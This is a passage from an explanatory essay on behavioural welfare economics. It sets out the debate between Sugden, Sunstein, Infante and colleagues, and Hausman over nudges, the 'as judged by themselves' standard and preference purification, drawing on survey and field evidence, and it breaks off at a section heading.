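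He suspects that most people who ignore health advice don't think they are making a mistake, and illustrates this with an imaginary questionnaire. Jane is in good health but seriously overweight. She knows what dieticians recommend and usually takes the cake anyway. Asked why on the questionnaire, she might say that she always resolves not to have cake and then can't resist it. But she might also choose one of these answers.

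- She gets a lot of pleasure from sweet food, and living to a great age doesn't appeal to her.
- She will eat better when she is a few years older, which may be procrastination.
- Most people she knows eat just as much sugar and fat, which may be conformity.
- Her grandparents were fat and lived to a ripe old age, so she probably will too. People often give too much weight to examples from their own lives.
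- Experts keep changing their minds, so cake may be good for her in a few years.
- She puts on weight whatever she eats, which may be self-deception about how much that is.

Jane admits to failing by her own standards only if she gives the answer about temptation, although a psychologist could find a familiar bias behind almost any of these answers. Sugden guesses that the temptation answer would be one of the less popular ones, because most people prefer not to explain their behaviour as an error. Jane might even admit to breaking her resolutions and add that she doesn't believe in being obsessive about them. If she says this when she is calm and there is no cake nearby, the director can't claim that she judges her own lunch to be a mistake, though a doctor may call her explanation a rationalisation.

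Sugden did not ask any real people these questions, and he presents his guess as a conjecture. Sunstein replies that whether people want nudges towards healthy lifestyles is an empirical question, and that the evidence shows they do. He also disputes Sugden's account of the standard's purpose.

### Paternalism about means

Sunstein says the purpose of the phrase "as judged by themselves" is to "discipline the content of paternalistic interventions". Choice architects may steer people only towards outcomes that those people would judge to be better. Sugden had assumed that Thaler and Sunstein added the phrase to fend off the charge of paternalism, but Sunstein denies this and says that they openly embrace a mild form of paternalism.

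Sunstein compares a good nudge to a GPS device. The driver enters a destination and the device picks the route. Sunstein regards this as paternalistic, since the device is supposed to find a better route than the driver would, but the driver still decides where to go. He calls it means paternalism, which overrides a person's choice of means to serve that person's own ends.

This suggests an answer to the case of Bill, although Sunstein doesn't discuss it. If Bill wants a long life, he is like a driver who has taken a wrong turn, and a warning about fat helps him reach a destination he has already chosen. The comparison is less helpful with Jane. If she would rather have the cake than the extra years, she and the dietician disagree about the destination. Sunstein accepts that means and ends are sometimes hard to separate, but thinks most cases are easy. Diet is probably a hard case, because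 people want both to enjoy their lunch and to stay healthy, and a nudge towards fruit makes lunch healthier but perhaps less enjoyable.

In a 2018 rejoinder, Sugden objects to the comparison between nudges and a GPS. He argues that if all expertise that people choose to use is paternalistic, then so are road atlases, car mechanics and gardeners, and the word loses any useful meaning. Cafeteria customers, unlike drivers who switch on a GPS, have not asked for guidance.

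Sugden grants that Thaler and Sunstein are open about being paternalists, but he still thinks they use the phrase "as judged by themselves" to head off criticism. He points to a passage in *Nudge* about making people's lives go better by their own preferences, "not those of some bureaucrat". He could be right even if the phrase does limit what paternalists may do, since such a limit is also a natural reply to complaints about paternalism. It matters more whether a choice architect can use the rule to decide what to do.

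### Where the standard gives an answer

Sunstein sorts the cases into three categories and thinks the standard gives a clear answer in two of them. In one of these two, people have clear preferences before they are nudged. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but sometimes forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Edna thinks joining her university's retirement plan is a terrific idea but has never got round to it, and she is glad when the university enrols her automatically. Sugden agrees that the standard works well for people like these.

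People in another category know they have self-control problems. Ted smokes and wishes he had never started, and the gruesome pictures on cigarette packets finally make him quit. Joan, a student, would like to drink less, and does so after her university tells students that four out of five of them drink no more than twice a month. Ted and Joan welcome these nudges both beforehand and afterwards. Sugden agrees about these cases too, and disputes only how common they are.

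The remaining category is harder because the nudge itself shapes what people want, or because people would be content with the result of more than one nudge. For example, Jonathan likes talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings persuade him that it is too dangerous. He is now glad to have stopped, but beforehand he would have said he wanted to carry on. Sunstein thinks it is a good question which of these judgements should count, and suggests that investigating people's welfare directly might answer it.

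### Mary's two health plans

In Sunstein's most difficult example, Mary, unlike Jonathan, has no view before the nudge. The default puts her in a Bronze health plan, which is cheaper than the Silver and Gold plans but covers less and has a higher deductible, the amount she must pay herself before the insurer pays anything. She prefers Bronze and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world where the default puts her in the Gold plan, she prefers Gold and again has no interest in switching.

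Suppose the person who sets the default wants to make Mary better off as judged by Mary. Asking her beforehand won't help, because she doesn't yet have a preference. If he puts her in either Bronze or Gold and then asks, she will sincerely say that the one she is in is better for her, so either default passes the test. Her approval is therefore no reason to choose one over the other. The same would be true of people's approval of an AI system that had already changed what they wanted.

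Gold, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, describe a field experiment at a conference where the organisers made the vegetarian meal the default at registration. The share choosing it rose from 13 to 89 percent, and 90 percent of those exposed to the new default said they approved of the change. Their approval is good evidence that the nudge annoyed hardly anyone, but it doesn't show that people would have been less happy with the meat.

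Sunstein concedes that the standard may not pick out a single answer in such cases, but says it still rules some answers out. His example is Gretchen, who makes no errors and enjoys the high-calorie meals in her employer's cafeteria. When her employer puts the salad and fruit in front, she eats those instead and enjoys them too. If she had disliked the salad, the new layout would have failed the test. Sunstein is not entirely comfortable with this, and recalls the last lines of George Orwell's *1984*, in which the defeated hero comes to love Big Brother.

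Sunstein thinks that deciding between Bronze and Gold requires either inquiring directly into Mary's welfare or finding out what informed people pick when they choose actively. Both suggestions are sensible, but neither leaves the decision to Mary's judgement. An inquiry into her welfare would have to weigh lower premiums against protection from a large bill, and how Mary weighs them depends on the plan she is in. The active choosers are other people, and as with Goldin and Reck's pension defaults, they may want different things from people who accept whatever they are given.

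Sugden thinks that even the approval in these stories is less stable than Sunstein supposes. In one of Sunstein's examples, Thomas, who is seriously ill, will have an operation if his doctor emphasises what he could lose by refusing it, and will refuse if the doctor emphasises what he could lose by having it. Sunstein says Thomas will be content either way. But suppose he agrees to the operation and then, shortly before it, sees a medical website that presents the same facts the other way round. He may now wish he had refused. The doctor influenced how he judged in one context, but did not give him a new preference that would last in others.

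Mary's satisfaction with Bronze might also last only until a friend tells her about an enormous hospital bill. So the standard has to specify the context in which people's judgements count. Sugden thinks this is why Thaler and Sunstein need latent preferences, which are supposed to be the same in every context. Sunstein sees no psychological problem with assuming that people often have preferences that ignorance or bias prevents them from satisfying. Sugden replies that psychology doesn't support the idea that people have context-independent preferences underneath their biases.

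### How many people admit to a self-control problem?

Surveys can help show how many people are like Ted and Joan. They are much less useful for the error-free reading, because people like Bill don't know they are making a mistake and so can't report it.

Sunstein surveyed about 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. He told them that many people believe they have a self-control issue, "whether large or small", gave eating, smoking, drinking and saving as examples, and asked whether they had any such issue. Some 55 percent somewhat agreed and 15 percent strongly agreed, while 22 percent disagreed and 8 percent were neutral. Sunstein calls this a preliminary test, but takes the 70 percent who agreed as a sign that Sugden's conjecture is wrong.

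Sugden replies that it is very easy to answer yes to the question, since a single small lapse in any part of life is enough. He adds that its opening words, "Many people believe", are themselves a nudge, of the same kind that persuaded Joan to drink less. The result is also compatible with his original guess. Jane could agree that she has some problem with self-control, perhaps because she puts off her tax return, and still say that she eats cake because she likes it. The survey gives the self-control reading some general support, but a cafeteria director can learn very little from it about the customers who take the cake.

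Sugden would prefer to see how many people use devices that restrain them. Some gambling websites have a "panic button" that lets customers lock themselves out of their accounts for a fixed period. He cites a news report that customers of a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users were locking about 3,000 accounts a week. That is about one user in 900 each week, or at most about 6 percent over a year at that rate.

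These people have acted on a judgement against their own gambling, which is better evidence than ticking a box. But the figure probably leaves out many others with the same problem. Some gamblers won't know about the button, and someone who can't stop gambling may find it hard to press. The share would also be low if most customers bet only now and then and had nothing to restrain.

### Approving of nudges for others and for oneself

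Sunstein also cites surveys, including his own work with Lucia Reisch, in which strong majorities in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Australia endorse nudges towards healthy lifestyles. Sugden accepts these results but says they measure political opinion. Someone may put up with a nudge as a small inconvenience because they believe it is good for other people.

Approval also depends a good deal on the kind of nudge. Jung and Mellers (2016), in *American attitudes toward nudges*, surveyed 250 and then 800 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and income. In the smaller survey, 58 percent supported putting salads and lower-calorie food first in school cafeterias and 25 percent opposed it. In the larger one, they compared defaults with nudges that gave people information for the same purpose.

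| Purpose | Support for a default | Support for information |
|---|---|---|
| Joining a basic medical plan | 57% | 88% |
| Joining a retirement savings plan | 57% | 88% |
| Paying off credit cards in full | 41% | 82% |
| Becoming an organ donor | 39% | 82% |
| Reusing hotel towels | 61% | 82% |

More people opposed the credit card and organ donation defaults than supported them. Respondents thought the defaults threatened their autonomy more than the information did, and that the information was more effective in helping people make good decisions. So support was strongest for nudges that help people act on their own judgement, as calorie labels or reminders might, and weaker for the kind that determines which health plan Mary prefers.

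Sunstein cites Jung and Mellers as evidence that people want nudges for themselves as well as for others. Jung and Mellers described each nudge's effects on "you" to some respondents and its effects on people and society to others, and found no overall difference in support. Sugden points out that the nudges would have affected everyone under either description, so respondents who read about "you" could still have been thinking of other people.

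An earlier study by Cornwell and Krantz, which Jung and Mellers discuss, found more support for policies when the rationale referred to people in general than when it referred to "you". But most of the policies were taxes, fines and tax breaks, so the study is only indirect evidence about nudges.

People's opinions of nudges also depend on what they think of the goal. According to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of research by Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers, people find nudges more unethical, coercive and manipulative when the examples serve political aims they oppose. Someone who approves of a nudge towards saving may therefore be expressing support for saving rather than for being nudged.

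Gold and colleagues came closer to Sugden's question. They described real interventions to about 1,700 people in the United States and Britain, and asked how acceptable it would be to use each one to change the respondent's own behaviour. On a scale from 1 to 9, the average rating was 7.28 for exercise, 6.97 for diet, 6.55 for smoking, 6.53 for alcohol and 4.72 for personal finance. The only intervention to score below the midpoint was a default that let a bank decide how to invest customers' money unless they opted out. When asked about psychological methods in general, 63 percent said nobody should use them to influence investment decisions.

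People who expected an intervention to work on them tended to find it more acceptable, partly because they also wanted to change their behaviour by that method. Gold and colleagues conclude that, in a sense, people accept these nudges because the nudges would make them better off as judged by themselves. This is probably the best survey evidence on health that the self-control reading applies widely, although it would also fit people like Luke, who want to change but have no trouble with temptation.

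But the evidence has some weaknesses. Respondents read in the introduction that all the methods aimed to help people make the best decisions for their own health and well-being, which Jane might have disputed. The same people also gave all the ratings in one sitting, so someone who liked the sound of a nudge may have rated it higher on every scale. And finding a nudge acceptable is a weaker attitude than wanting it. Fewer than one in six respondents smoked, and the rest could accept pictures of damaged lungs on cigarette packets without being nudged themselves.

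### What people will pay for a nudge, or to avoid one

Economists can measure how much people want a nudge by offering them choices between the nudge and money. Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, did this with home energy reports, letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save. A utility in New York State sent about 10,000 households up to four of these letters over one winter, then offered them a series of choices. One might be between a $10 cheque and a $9 cheque with another winter of reports. A household that chose the reports valued them at $1 or more. Other choices let households give up money to avoid the reports, and households actually received the cheques or letters they had chosen.

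In the working-paper version, Allcott and Kessler (2016) say they treat these valuations as an accurate measure of people's welfare because the households already knew what the reports were like. This is quite close to taking people at their word. Nobody has to work out what the households would want with unlimited cognitive abilities, and agreeing costs them something, unlike in an opinion survey.

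The average household would pay about $2.80 for a second winter of energy reports, according to *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that helped fund the study. But one household in five would pay at least $9, and 34 percent did not want the reports even for free. Under the programme's normal rules, the households that did not want the reports would keep receiving them unless they contacted the company to opt out. A survey of approval might have made the programme look like a straightforward success.

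The households had reasons to be lukewarm about the reports. Saving energy meant spending money and time, putting up with colder rooms and, in some cases, feeling guilty. J-PAL puts these costs at about $2.10 per household. Net of these costs, the reports benefited society by $0.77 per household, and an evaluation that ignored the costs would have overstated the benefit almost fourfold. Allcott and Kessler calculate that the utility could double the gains by using a prediction algorithm to choose which households to nudge.

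The study can't show whether households wanted help with self-control or simply liked the information. The reports also aren't purely a way to make people better off as they themselves judge it, since utilities also send them to meet official energy-saving targets. The valuations also depended on context. The researchers reminded some randomly chosen households that the reports compared them with their neighbours. These households offered $0.69 less on average than those that got no reminder, although all of them had already been receiving the comparison in the post.

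## Why do critics say that no rational agent exists behind inconsistent choices?

To purify the preferences of Allcott and Kessler's New York households, an economist would have to assume that an error-free household would value the energy reports the same with or without the reminder about its neighbours. Earlier critics had objected that such preferences are hard to discover in practice, but Infante and colleagues object more radically that they may not exist.

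### The argument step by step

Set out as numbered premises, their argument is roughly this.

1. Purified preferences can guide a choice architect only if they are consistent. They must rank the options she is deciding between, and the ranking must stay the same when the display changes.
2. Purified preferences are subjective. They are judgements that a person forms in her own mind about what is good for her, and they need not match any outside fact, such as her weight or her bank balance.
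3. No outside fact can therefore guarantee that they are consistent.
4. If they are consistent anyway, the consistency must come from how she reasons. She must be capable of some form of reasoning that would, if she made no errors, give her a complete ranking that ignores the display.
5. Nobody has described this form of reasoning.
6. Economists are therefore not entitled to assume that consistent preferences lie behind inconsistent choices, or to treat the inconsistency itself as proof of an error.

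Ranking three sticks illustrates the third premise. A ranking by length can't be circular, because if stick A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. But nothing about the sticks prevents someone from liking A more than B, B more than C, and C more than A.

An economist could avoid this conclusion by rejecting the second premise. She could say that fruit is better for the cafeteria customer because it will help him live longer, and her ranking would then be as consistent as the life expectancy figures. But Infante and colleagues ask why anyone who believed this would work out what the customer would choose without error. It would be simpler to look up the figures. The words "as judged by themselves" would also serve no purpose.

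Sugden (2015), in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, points out that decision theory is not a theory of reasoning. It sets conditions that a person's preferences must meet together but leaves open how she arrives at them, just as the rule that accounts must balance leaves open what to spend. Economists can therefore have written a great deal about rational choice without anyone having described the right form of reasoning.

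Hausman's account of preference comes closest to filling the gap because it starts from a person's reasons. But he accepts that sound reasoning may leave some pairs of options unranked, and those may be the very pairs where the display affects people's choices.

The critics' conclusion is more modest than the phrase "no rational agent" suggests. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), replying to Hausman in *‘On the Econ within’*, say there is "no general reason to expect" that context-independent latent preferences exist. A person may still have such preferences about a particular choice, but an economist would need evidence of that.

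### The agent and the shell

Infante and colleagues find that behavioural welfare economics treats each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell, able to act on the world only through that shell. If a customer overlooks the fruit, the shell has failed to pass on information. If she misjudges how eating a slice of cake every day will affect her, the shell has miscalculated. If she decides on fruit but takes cake, the shell has failed to carry out the agent's decision. Purifying her preferences means working out what the agent would have done if the shell had worked properly.

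Infante and colleagues find the clearest signs of this picture in a 2010 article by Hausman and Welch, who worry that nudges exploiting flaws in people's decision-making risk "circumventing the individual's will", whereas rational persuasion leaves people in control. Infante and colleagues ask who this individual is. They argue that real customers respond to displays as well as to arguments, so if a display can only circumvent the individual's will, that individual must respond to arguments alone. This inference is a little hasty. A salesman who gets a customer drunk also circumvents her will, but we wouldn't conclude from this that she has a perfectly rational agent inside her.

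Infante and colleagues use "inner rational agent" as a name for the supposed ability to reason without error and so form judgements that do not vary with context. They object that economists proceed as if everyone had this ability. They don't accuse behavioural economists of believing in a literal agent in the head, and no behavioural economist does.

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, explains why it is implausible that a rational agent with settled preferences lies behind every inconsistent choice. Suppose you are choosing between a small flat with a short commute and a large flat close to nature with a long commute. You pick the small one after an annoying journey, but the large one if the estate agent has beautiful pictures of nature on the wall. If a rational agent inside you had a settled preference all along, at least one of these choices went against your own better judgement.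 Thoma says this may sometimes happen, but clearly not always. You may not have decided how much a shorter commute matters compared with living near the woods.

### Rational choice needs an explanation too

Infante and colleagues take part of their case from Daniel Kahneman, one of the founders of behavioural economics. In 1996 Kahneman commented on a paper by the economist Charles Plott, who thought that people have coherent preferences and discover them with practice and sufficient incentives. On Plott's view, economists need psychology only to explain departures from rational choice. Kahneman called this division of labour "deeply problematic".

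He compared it to the study of vision, as Sugden (2024) recounts in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*. People overestimate distances in fog because they treat blur as a sign that something is far away. The error is a clue to how people judge distance in general, since the same habit helps them judge correctly on most days. A psychologist who took accurate vision for granted and explained only the illusions would miss this connection.

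If Kahneman is right, economists can't assume that the customer's "correct" choice needs no explanation. She may take the fruit when it is in front for the same reason she takes the cake when that is in front. A surveyor can measure the distance to a tree in the fog and show that someone misjudged it, but nobody can measure whether the customer was right to take the cake.

Plott's hypothesis is at least testable. Sugden and his colleagues ran experiments in which people repeated the same kinds of task for real money, and departures from expected utility theory often persisted. In his 2015 paper, Sugden sums up 25 years of such research by saying that some anomalies seem to fade with some kinds of experience. The anomalies that fade look like mistakes, but an economist can't rely on experience to remove the rest.

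Kahneman did not accept the critique. When Sugden sent him the paper in 2015, he replied that his objection to Plott did not apply to Thaler and Sunstein, because he thought they never needed people to be fully consistent. He thought people often feel that some of their choices express their "true self" better than others, usually the choices they make when they are calm and have time to reflect. For example, many people feel that eating fewer sweets would better reflect their true self.

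Kahneman described an informal study in which people said whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing one they had paid for, and whether they would buy one after losing the same amount in cash. Those who considered the lost ticket first and refused to replace it often changed their minds after considering the lost cash. Those who considered the lost cash first said they would buy a ticket, and gave the same answer about the lost ticket. Kahneman inferred that people regard the answer about cash as more truly theirs. With other pairs of questions, he said, people could not choose between their conflicting answers, and he accepted that they then had no true preference.

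This kind of evidence is promising because the people themselves decide which answer counts. But Sugden replied that it works only if their opinion of their true self is stable. Someone who has just eaten a salad may identify with the self that avoids sweets, but at a birthday party she may find that self a bit joyless. His later paper, *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, proposes that context-dependence "goes all the way down", from what people choose to what they think matters in life. Sugden and Kahneman agreed that their disagreement was largely empirical. An informal study can't settle it.

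### Would SuperReasoner take the cake?

Thaler and Sunstein joke that traditional economists imagine people with the mind of Einstein, the memory of an IBM supercomputer and the willpower of Gandhi. Readers of *Nudge* may conclude that a display can sway real people because they lack these abilities. Infante and colleagues test this conclusion with a thought experiment.

Joe is an ordinary man who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter, and would pay slightly more for it. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes and feelings, but also has unlimited attention, intelligence and self-control, and remembers everything ever published. A cafeteria director who wants to make Joe better off by Joe's own judgement needs to know what SuperReasoner would take, and whether he would take the same dish regardless of which one was at the front.

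One reason comes from the game theorist Michael Bacharach, who argued that decision theory cannot settle which options count as the same, because someone has to describe the options before the theory can apply. When the cake is in front, Joe may see a choice between "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back". When the order is reversed, he may see "the apple at the front" and "the cake at the back". He prefers the cake in the first case and the apple in the second, which is inconsistent only to an observer who treats the cake at the front and the cake at the back as the same thing. SuperReasoner could therefore obey the theory perfectly and still choose whatever is in front.

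The critique would be weaker if it rested entirely on the claim that moving a dish always creates a new option. If that were true, nobody would ever violate context-independence, and there would be no inconsistency to argue about. Surroundings sometimes change an option, as in Thoma's example of a restaurant's decor, which can affect how much someone enjoys the meal. But hardly anyone thinks a cake becomes a different cake when it is moved a metre along the counter. Infante and colleagues admit that Bacharach's point has less force against Hausman, whose rational person can recognise that the position of the food ought not to matter.

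So Infante and colleagues suppose that SuperReasoner also recognises that being in front doesn't make the cake more valuable. He knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake, and he has to weigh one against the other. If there were a formula for doing this, he could apply it instantly, but they know of no argument, in economics or elsewhere, that such a formula exists. If his reasons leave cake and fruit unranked, he still isn't indifferent between them, because indifference would mean he had judged them exactly equal.

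Infante and colleagues imagine a perfectly rational version of Joe who still has Joe's feelings and is drawn to whichever food is in front. He has the willpower to resist the cake if his reasons favour the fruit, but they favour neither, so he has nothing to resist. Infante and colleagues argue that he breaks no principle of sound reasoning by following his inclination. He can take the cake on Monday and, after the counter is rearranged, the fruit on Tuesday, without making an error on either day.

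This is the stronger of the two arguments, but it assumes that Joe's reasons don't settle what he should choose. If he has a serious heart condition and wants above all to see his daughter grow up, they probably do. The director would have to find out which customers are in that position, and she can't learn this from their choices at the counter.

### Is there a correct amount of attention?

Someone might object that SuperReasoner might not be drawn to the front of the display as Joe is, because the display works by attracting attention and SuperReasoner already has perfect attention. The objection succeeds if Joe takes the cake only because he hasn't seen the fruit. But a display can also affect how much weight people give to things they have seen, and it is hard to say what perfect attention would mean in that case.

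Sugden illustrates the difficulty with the Amsterdam office workers who ordered more Mars bars when they were hungry. A Mars bar gives more energy and an apple is healthier, and each worker had to weigh such qualities against each other. Hunger made the workers think more about energy. Sugden suggests that this tendency is useful in general, since a hungry animal needs to be alert to food. The tendency explains what the workers chose both when they were hungry and when they weren't, without assuming that they had a true preference.

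To say which choice was correct, an economist would have to say how much attention each quality deserves. If she gives every quality equal attention, the result depends on how she counts them. The apple does better if health and slimness count as two advantages than if they count as one. She also cannot define the right amount of attention as whatever would reveal the true preference, because the true preference is what she is trying to find.

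Sugden examines a model in which economists do specify the right amount. Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer imagine a customer choosing between a French wine and a cheaper Austrian one. Suppose she rates their quality at 9 and 6 out of 10. In a shop they cost $20 and $10, so the French wine is twice the price but only one and a half times as good, and the price stands out. In a restaurant they cost $50 and $40, so the French wine is only 25% more expensive, and its quality stands out. In the model, she gives extra weight to whatever stands out, so she may buy the Austrian wine in the shop and the French wine in the restaurant, although the price difference is $10 in both places.

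Bordalo and colleagues call it rational to give price and quality their normal weights, and treat any departure from those weights as a distortion. Suppose, for illustration, that a customer multiplies the weight of whichever attribute stands out by 1.2 and the weight of the other by 0.8. The table compares two customers who differ in how much they value a point of quality.

| | A point is worth $3.00 | A point is worth $3.50 |
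|---|---|---|
| Value of the French wine's three extra points | $9.00 | $10.50 |
| "Rational" choice, at $10 extra | Austrian | French |
| Shop: weighted quality against weighted price | $7.20 against $12: Austrian | $8.40 against $12: Austrian |
| Restaurant: weighted quality against weighted price | $10.80 against $8: French | $12.60 against $8: French |

The customers have opposite "rational" preferences and make exactly the same choices. The shift in attention explains why each of them switches, whichever wine she is supposed to prefer underneath. With more observations, an economist could work out what a point of quality is worth to each customer at the normal weights, but would still need a reason to call those weights correct. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that people reveal their rational valuations when they consider one product on its own, with no price in mind. Sugden finds this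 very optimistic, because people who have to value something in isolation tend to base their answer on whatever number they hear first.

Psychologists have a more detailed model of deliberation, called decision field theory, and Sugden finds no inner agent there either. In this model, the attention of a woman deciding whether to buy or rent a house shifts between the thought that prices will rise, which favours buying, and the thought that they will fall, which favours renting. Each thought moves her towards one option, and she decides once she leans far enough. If she spends 60 percent of the time thinking about rising prices, she will tend to choose as if they had a 60 percent chance of rising. This describes how she decides, but the time she spends on a thought is not evidence that it is true.

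### System 2 as the inner agent

Many psychologists distinguish a fast, automatic System 1 from a slow, reflective System 2, and Thaler and Sunstein use this distinction in *Nudge* to organise their account of human error. Defenders of purification might identify System 2 as the inner rational agent and System 1 as the faulty shell around it.

Infante and colleagues reply that slow, reflective thinking is not necessarily consistent. Defenders of preference purification would have to show that System 2 produces complete preferences that ignore irrelevant context, and dual-process theory itself gives some reason to doubt this. System 1 evolved much earlier, so it must once have been able to guide behaviour on its own. System 2 may never have had to work without it. Kahneman describes System 1 as calling on System 2 when it runs into difficulty, which suggests that System 2 assists System 1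 but could not replace it.

The evolutionary argument is only suggestive, since a system that evolved late can still become good at working independently. But those who identify System 2 with the inner agent need to show that it has done so. Even a customer who thinks for ten minutes about cake and health has to decide how much each matters, and the cake in front of her may affect her answer.

Some economists model a person as having two systems, one of which is highly rational. Bernheim and Rangel explain drug addiction by supposing that a person switches between a "cold" mode, which can solve difficult planning problems, and a "hot" mode, which responds automatically to cues. Infante and colleagues think this may reasonably describe someone who repeatedly tries to quit and fails. They are more sceptical when Drew Fudenberg and David Levine use a similar model to explain why students in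 laboratories avoid small gambles. In that model, the typical student has deliberately limited her own access to cash to control her spending, a description in which few students would recognise themselves.

### Does a rational person have to rank everything?

SuperReasoner could follow the display only because his reasons left cake and fruit unranked. Infante and colleagues see no good reason to require that a rational person form a preference between any two options he faces. If SuperReasoner did accept that requirement, he would have to make up a preference, and the director would have no way of knowing which one. It would also be strange to say that the preference had been Joe's all along.

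Savage's second thoughts about the Allais gambles are a real example. His first choices violated his own theory, so he imagined the prizes as depending on a draw from 100 numbered tickets. He saw that 89 of the tickets made no difference to either decision, and that both decisions depended on whether he would exchange a guaranteed $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. He found that he would not, so he reversed one of his original choices, and it seemed to him that he had corrected an error.

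Savage was entitled to resolve the conflict this way, but his answer to the question about the ten-in-eleven chance was itself another choice made in a particular context. He let it overrule the others because he felt surer of it. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that this was the only correct resolution. Savage ended up with consistent preferences because he wanted to obey the theory and worked at it. His example doesn't show which preferences a doctor or a financial adviser should attribute to a client who has done neither.

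The best-known argument for consistency is that a trader can exploit people who lack it. Suppose someone prefers soup to a sandwich, a sandwich to salad, and salad to soup. If she has the soup, she will pay a cent to swap it for the salad, another cent to swap that for the sandwich, and a third to get the soup back. She ends up with the lunch she started with and three cents less. Economists call this a money pump, because the trader can repeat these trades until she runs out of money.

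Infante and colleagues answer that a person can be safe from money pumps without having a ranking at all. Their example is someone who never exchanges anything. If she has cake she keeps it, and if she has fruit she keeps that, whatever anyone offers her. No ranking explains this behaviour, unless she is indifferent between all options. She will miss many good bargains, so this is hardly a sensible way to live, but no trader can take money from her.

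Joe will pay a little extra for whichever dish is in front, so an unscrupulous director could keep rearranging the counter and charging him to swap. SuperReasoner would foresee this and could protect himself with a simple rule, such as never paying to exchange a dish once he has taken it. He would still take the cake when it was in front and the fruit when that was in front, but the director would make no money from rearranging them.

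### What mistake do the Allais choosers make?

When Bleichrodt and colleagues correct risky choices, they treat people's uneven weighting of probabilities as an error. Infante and colleagues ask where the error is, since people who face the Allais gambles have just read the odds. Someone who has been told that an outcome has a 1 percent chance will say so if asked.

The weighting would be a mistake of reasoning only if she knew how much utility each prize has for her, believed that she ought to maximise expected utility, and then did the calculation with the wrong probabilities while thinking they were right. Infante and colleagues find it implausible that real people reason like this. A person who picks the certain $500,000 may simply feel that losing a sure fortune would be dreadful, and that an 11 percent chance is much the same as a 10 percent one.

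She chooses as if she had false beliefs about the odds, but it doesn't follow that she has any. Expected utility theory predicts many choices fairly well because most people like bigger prizes and better chances of winning them. It is therefore a rough guide to what people choose, but it doesn't show how they decide. Her case differs from that of a gambler who thinks tails is due after three heads, because the gambler has a false belief about the coin and can find out that it is false.

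A defender could still call it unreasonable to care so much more about the last percentage point before certainty than about any other. This is a claim about how people ought to value risks, and though it may be right, the person who took the sure $500,000 might reject it. Bleichrodt and colleagues are more open about this than many economists. They admit, in a passage that Infante and colleagues quote, that their assumptions are controversial, including "the very existence of true underlying preferences", but defend them as the best available when someone has to decide with poor data.

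### Plain mistakes and hard cases

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical energy. The argument against purification doesn't apply there, because the customer ranks the tariffs by price, and a ranking by price can't be circular or change with the layout of a website.

In his response to the six comments, Sugden also accepts an example of Bernheim's. Norma must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has been told what is in them but misremembers, and takes the yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas. If she would have taken the red box after looking inside both, it is reasonable to say that the red box was better for her. An economist who says this is correcting her belief about what was in the box without changing her taste in fruit.

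Sugden does not agree with Bernheim about another case, an experiment on compound interest. People valued investments described in two ways. For example, $100 invested today might be described as returning $201 in 12 years or as earning 6 percent a year, compounded, over the same period. The two descriptions are equivalent, but many people value them differently. Bernheim and his co-authors conclude that if someone misunderstands compound interest, her valuation of the dollar version is the correct one. Sugden objects that a final sum and a rate of return are like two languages for the same facts, and neither is more correct. He also doubts that someone with no training in finance forms any belief about the payout, right or wrong, when she hears the rate.

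Bernheim has the stronger argument here. Someone who hears "6 percent a year" and can't do the calculation doesn't know how much money she will have, which is what most people who save want to know. Telling her the figure is much like letting Norma look in the box. If the comparison holds, economists can correct rather more choices than Sugden allows, provided the choices rest on a misunderstanding. *Permissible preference purification* (2024) draws a similar lesson from the critique, arguing that economists must establish the source of a context-dependent choice before they can tell whether they may correct it.

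The critique doesn't settle whether governments should be paternalistic, a question Infante and colleagues set aside. They point out that people can combine views on purification and paternalism in different ways. Hausman favours purification as a way to measure welfare but has serious reservations about nudging. Someone else could accept the whole critique and still want school cafeterias to put the fruit first, but she would have to argue that eating it will make children healthier, not that every child who now takes it had really wanted it all along. The critique also doesn't affect nudges with other aims, such as letters that get people to pay their taxes on time, because a government can send them to collect the money without believing that the late payers were making a mistake.

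## Can purified preferences be defended without an inner rational agent?

Hausman was one of the first to answer the critique, in a 2016 comment. He agreed that nobody has an inner rational agent but denied that purifying preferences requires one. His answer depends on his views about what preferences are and how they relate to welfare.

### Preferences as evidence of welfare

In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) defines a preference as an evaluation with the three features named in the title. It is comparative because it ranks one thing against another, whereas someone can want both cake and fruit without ranking them. It is subjective because it exists in the person's mind, and it leads to a choice only in combination with her beliefs about what is available. It is total because it takes in everything she thinks relevant to the choice, including her moral commitments.

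If preferences are total, a person can prefer something without thinking it better for herself. Hausman's example is Abigail, who wants the Republicans to win back the Senate although she is rightly convinced that the result won't affect her own interests. People can also prefer what is worse for them because they have their facts wrong. For both reasons, Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, deny that welfare consists in getting what one prefers. On their evidential account, a person's preferences are good but fallible evidence of her welfare when they concern her own welfare, fit the relevant facts and are free of rational flaws such as a circular ranking.

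Infante and colleagues asked why anyone who believed in objective facts about welfare would bother to work out what a customer would choose without error. On the evidential account, the reason is that people usually know more than an economist does about their own tastes and lives, so their corrected preferences can help the economist find out what is good for them, even if those preferences don't make it good.

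Hausman also accepts much of what the critics say about psychology. He thinks nobody has a complete and transitive ranking of everything they might face, which would be "a remarkable intellectual achievement". Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on how much dinner he has eaten, whether he is on a diet and whether the ice cream is likely to drip on his suit. As an approximation, economists can still treat people as having consistent preferences when the options are few and the context stays the same. This may be true of choosing from a short list of cars, but it is not true of choosing in a cafeteria where the director keeps moving the food.

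### The sugar binges

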